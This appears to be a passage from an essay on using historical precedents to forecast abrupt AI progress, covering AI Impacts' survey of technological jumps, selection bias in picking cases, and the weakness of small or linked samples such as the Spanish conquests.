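The missile is perhaps the most instructive case for AI. Rockets improved steadily, but a ballistic missile has to travel at several thousand knots to cross an ocean, and the fastest aircraft that had made the crossing flew at under 300 knots. The first rockets able to cross were therefore much faster than any aircraft that had. AI could make a similar jump if it improves steadily at parts of a job and then becomes able to do the whole job. Grace points out that anyone watching rocket speeds could have seen the jump coming.

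### Choosing cases by their outcome

Large, robust jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent. AI Impacts gathered about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for pictures of abrupt graphs. It then favoured cases that looked likely to contain jumps and had usable data. For this reason, AI Impacts says the 32 per cent is at best a loose upper bound on the chance that a technology has such a jump.

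An invented example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 technologies have a large jump, and that people suggest 60 per cent of those but only 4 per cent of the rest. The researchers would receive 30 suggestions with jumps and 38 without. Technologies with jumps would make up 44 per cent of their sample, although they are only 5 per cent of the 1,000.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. It judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. It considered 12 of the jumps big and guessed that a third of those would count as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense. That gives 4 out of 50, or 8 per cent, a quarter of the rate in the survey. The judgements were quick and the one-third is a guess, but one would expect a lower rate from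 such a list.

One reader of his study objected that whether progress is continuous depends on who is watching, and asked how gradual the improvement of large ships had seemed to the Aztecs. This matters for arguments about who will dominate, because a rival who sees only the finished technology has no time to prepare.

Many other precedents for dominance, including the conquistadors and Wagner's "sleeping beauties", were also chosen for their outcome. The rise of humans is the extreme case, since nobody could have been here to study it if it had failed. Sceptics can make the same mistake by citing only technologies that spread slowly. Cases chosen this way can show that something is possible and how it happened, but not how often it happens.

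### Linked cases and small numbers

Even a long list of precedents may contain less evidence than it seems, because the precedents can be related. Four of AI Impacts' ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and the *Great Eastern*, another of the ten, laid the second telegraph cable. The Iberian conquests are linked more closely, since the conquerors had similar ships and weapons and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

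Suppose each conquest is three times as likely to succeed if small forces with a modest advantage can generally win. Three independent successes would multiply the odds of that claim by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. But if all three succeeded for the same reasons, together they might multiply the odds by little more than 3. Each victory provides less separate evidence the more it depended on what the conquerors had in common.

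A few cases are weak evidence even if they are independent. Hanson's growth modes and Ding's theory each rest on only three. If a pattern held only half the time, three cases in a row would still fit it one time in eight. False explanations are also easy to find for so few cases. Imagine two conquests that succeeded and one that failed, and 24 irrelevant features, each as likely to be present as absent. On average, three of those features will by chance be present in both successes and absent from the failure.

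A single case can be enough when researchers control the conditions and understand what they are testing. One nuclear explosion in New Mexico showed that atomic bombs work. Historians can't control conditions, but they can choose their cases before looking at the results. A fairer study of conquest by small forces would list every Spanish and Portuguese expedition into new territory between 1490 and 1600, and only then record how each one ended. The failures of Narváez and de Soto would count as much as the successes of Cortés and Pizarro. The expeditions still had similar ships, weapons and diseases, so their success rate might not apply to other periods.
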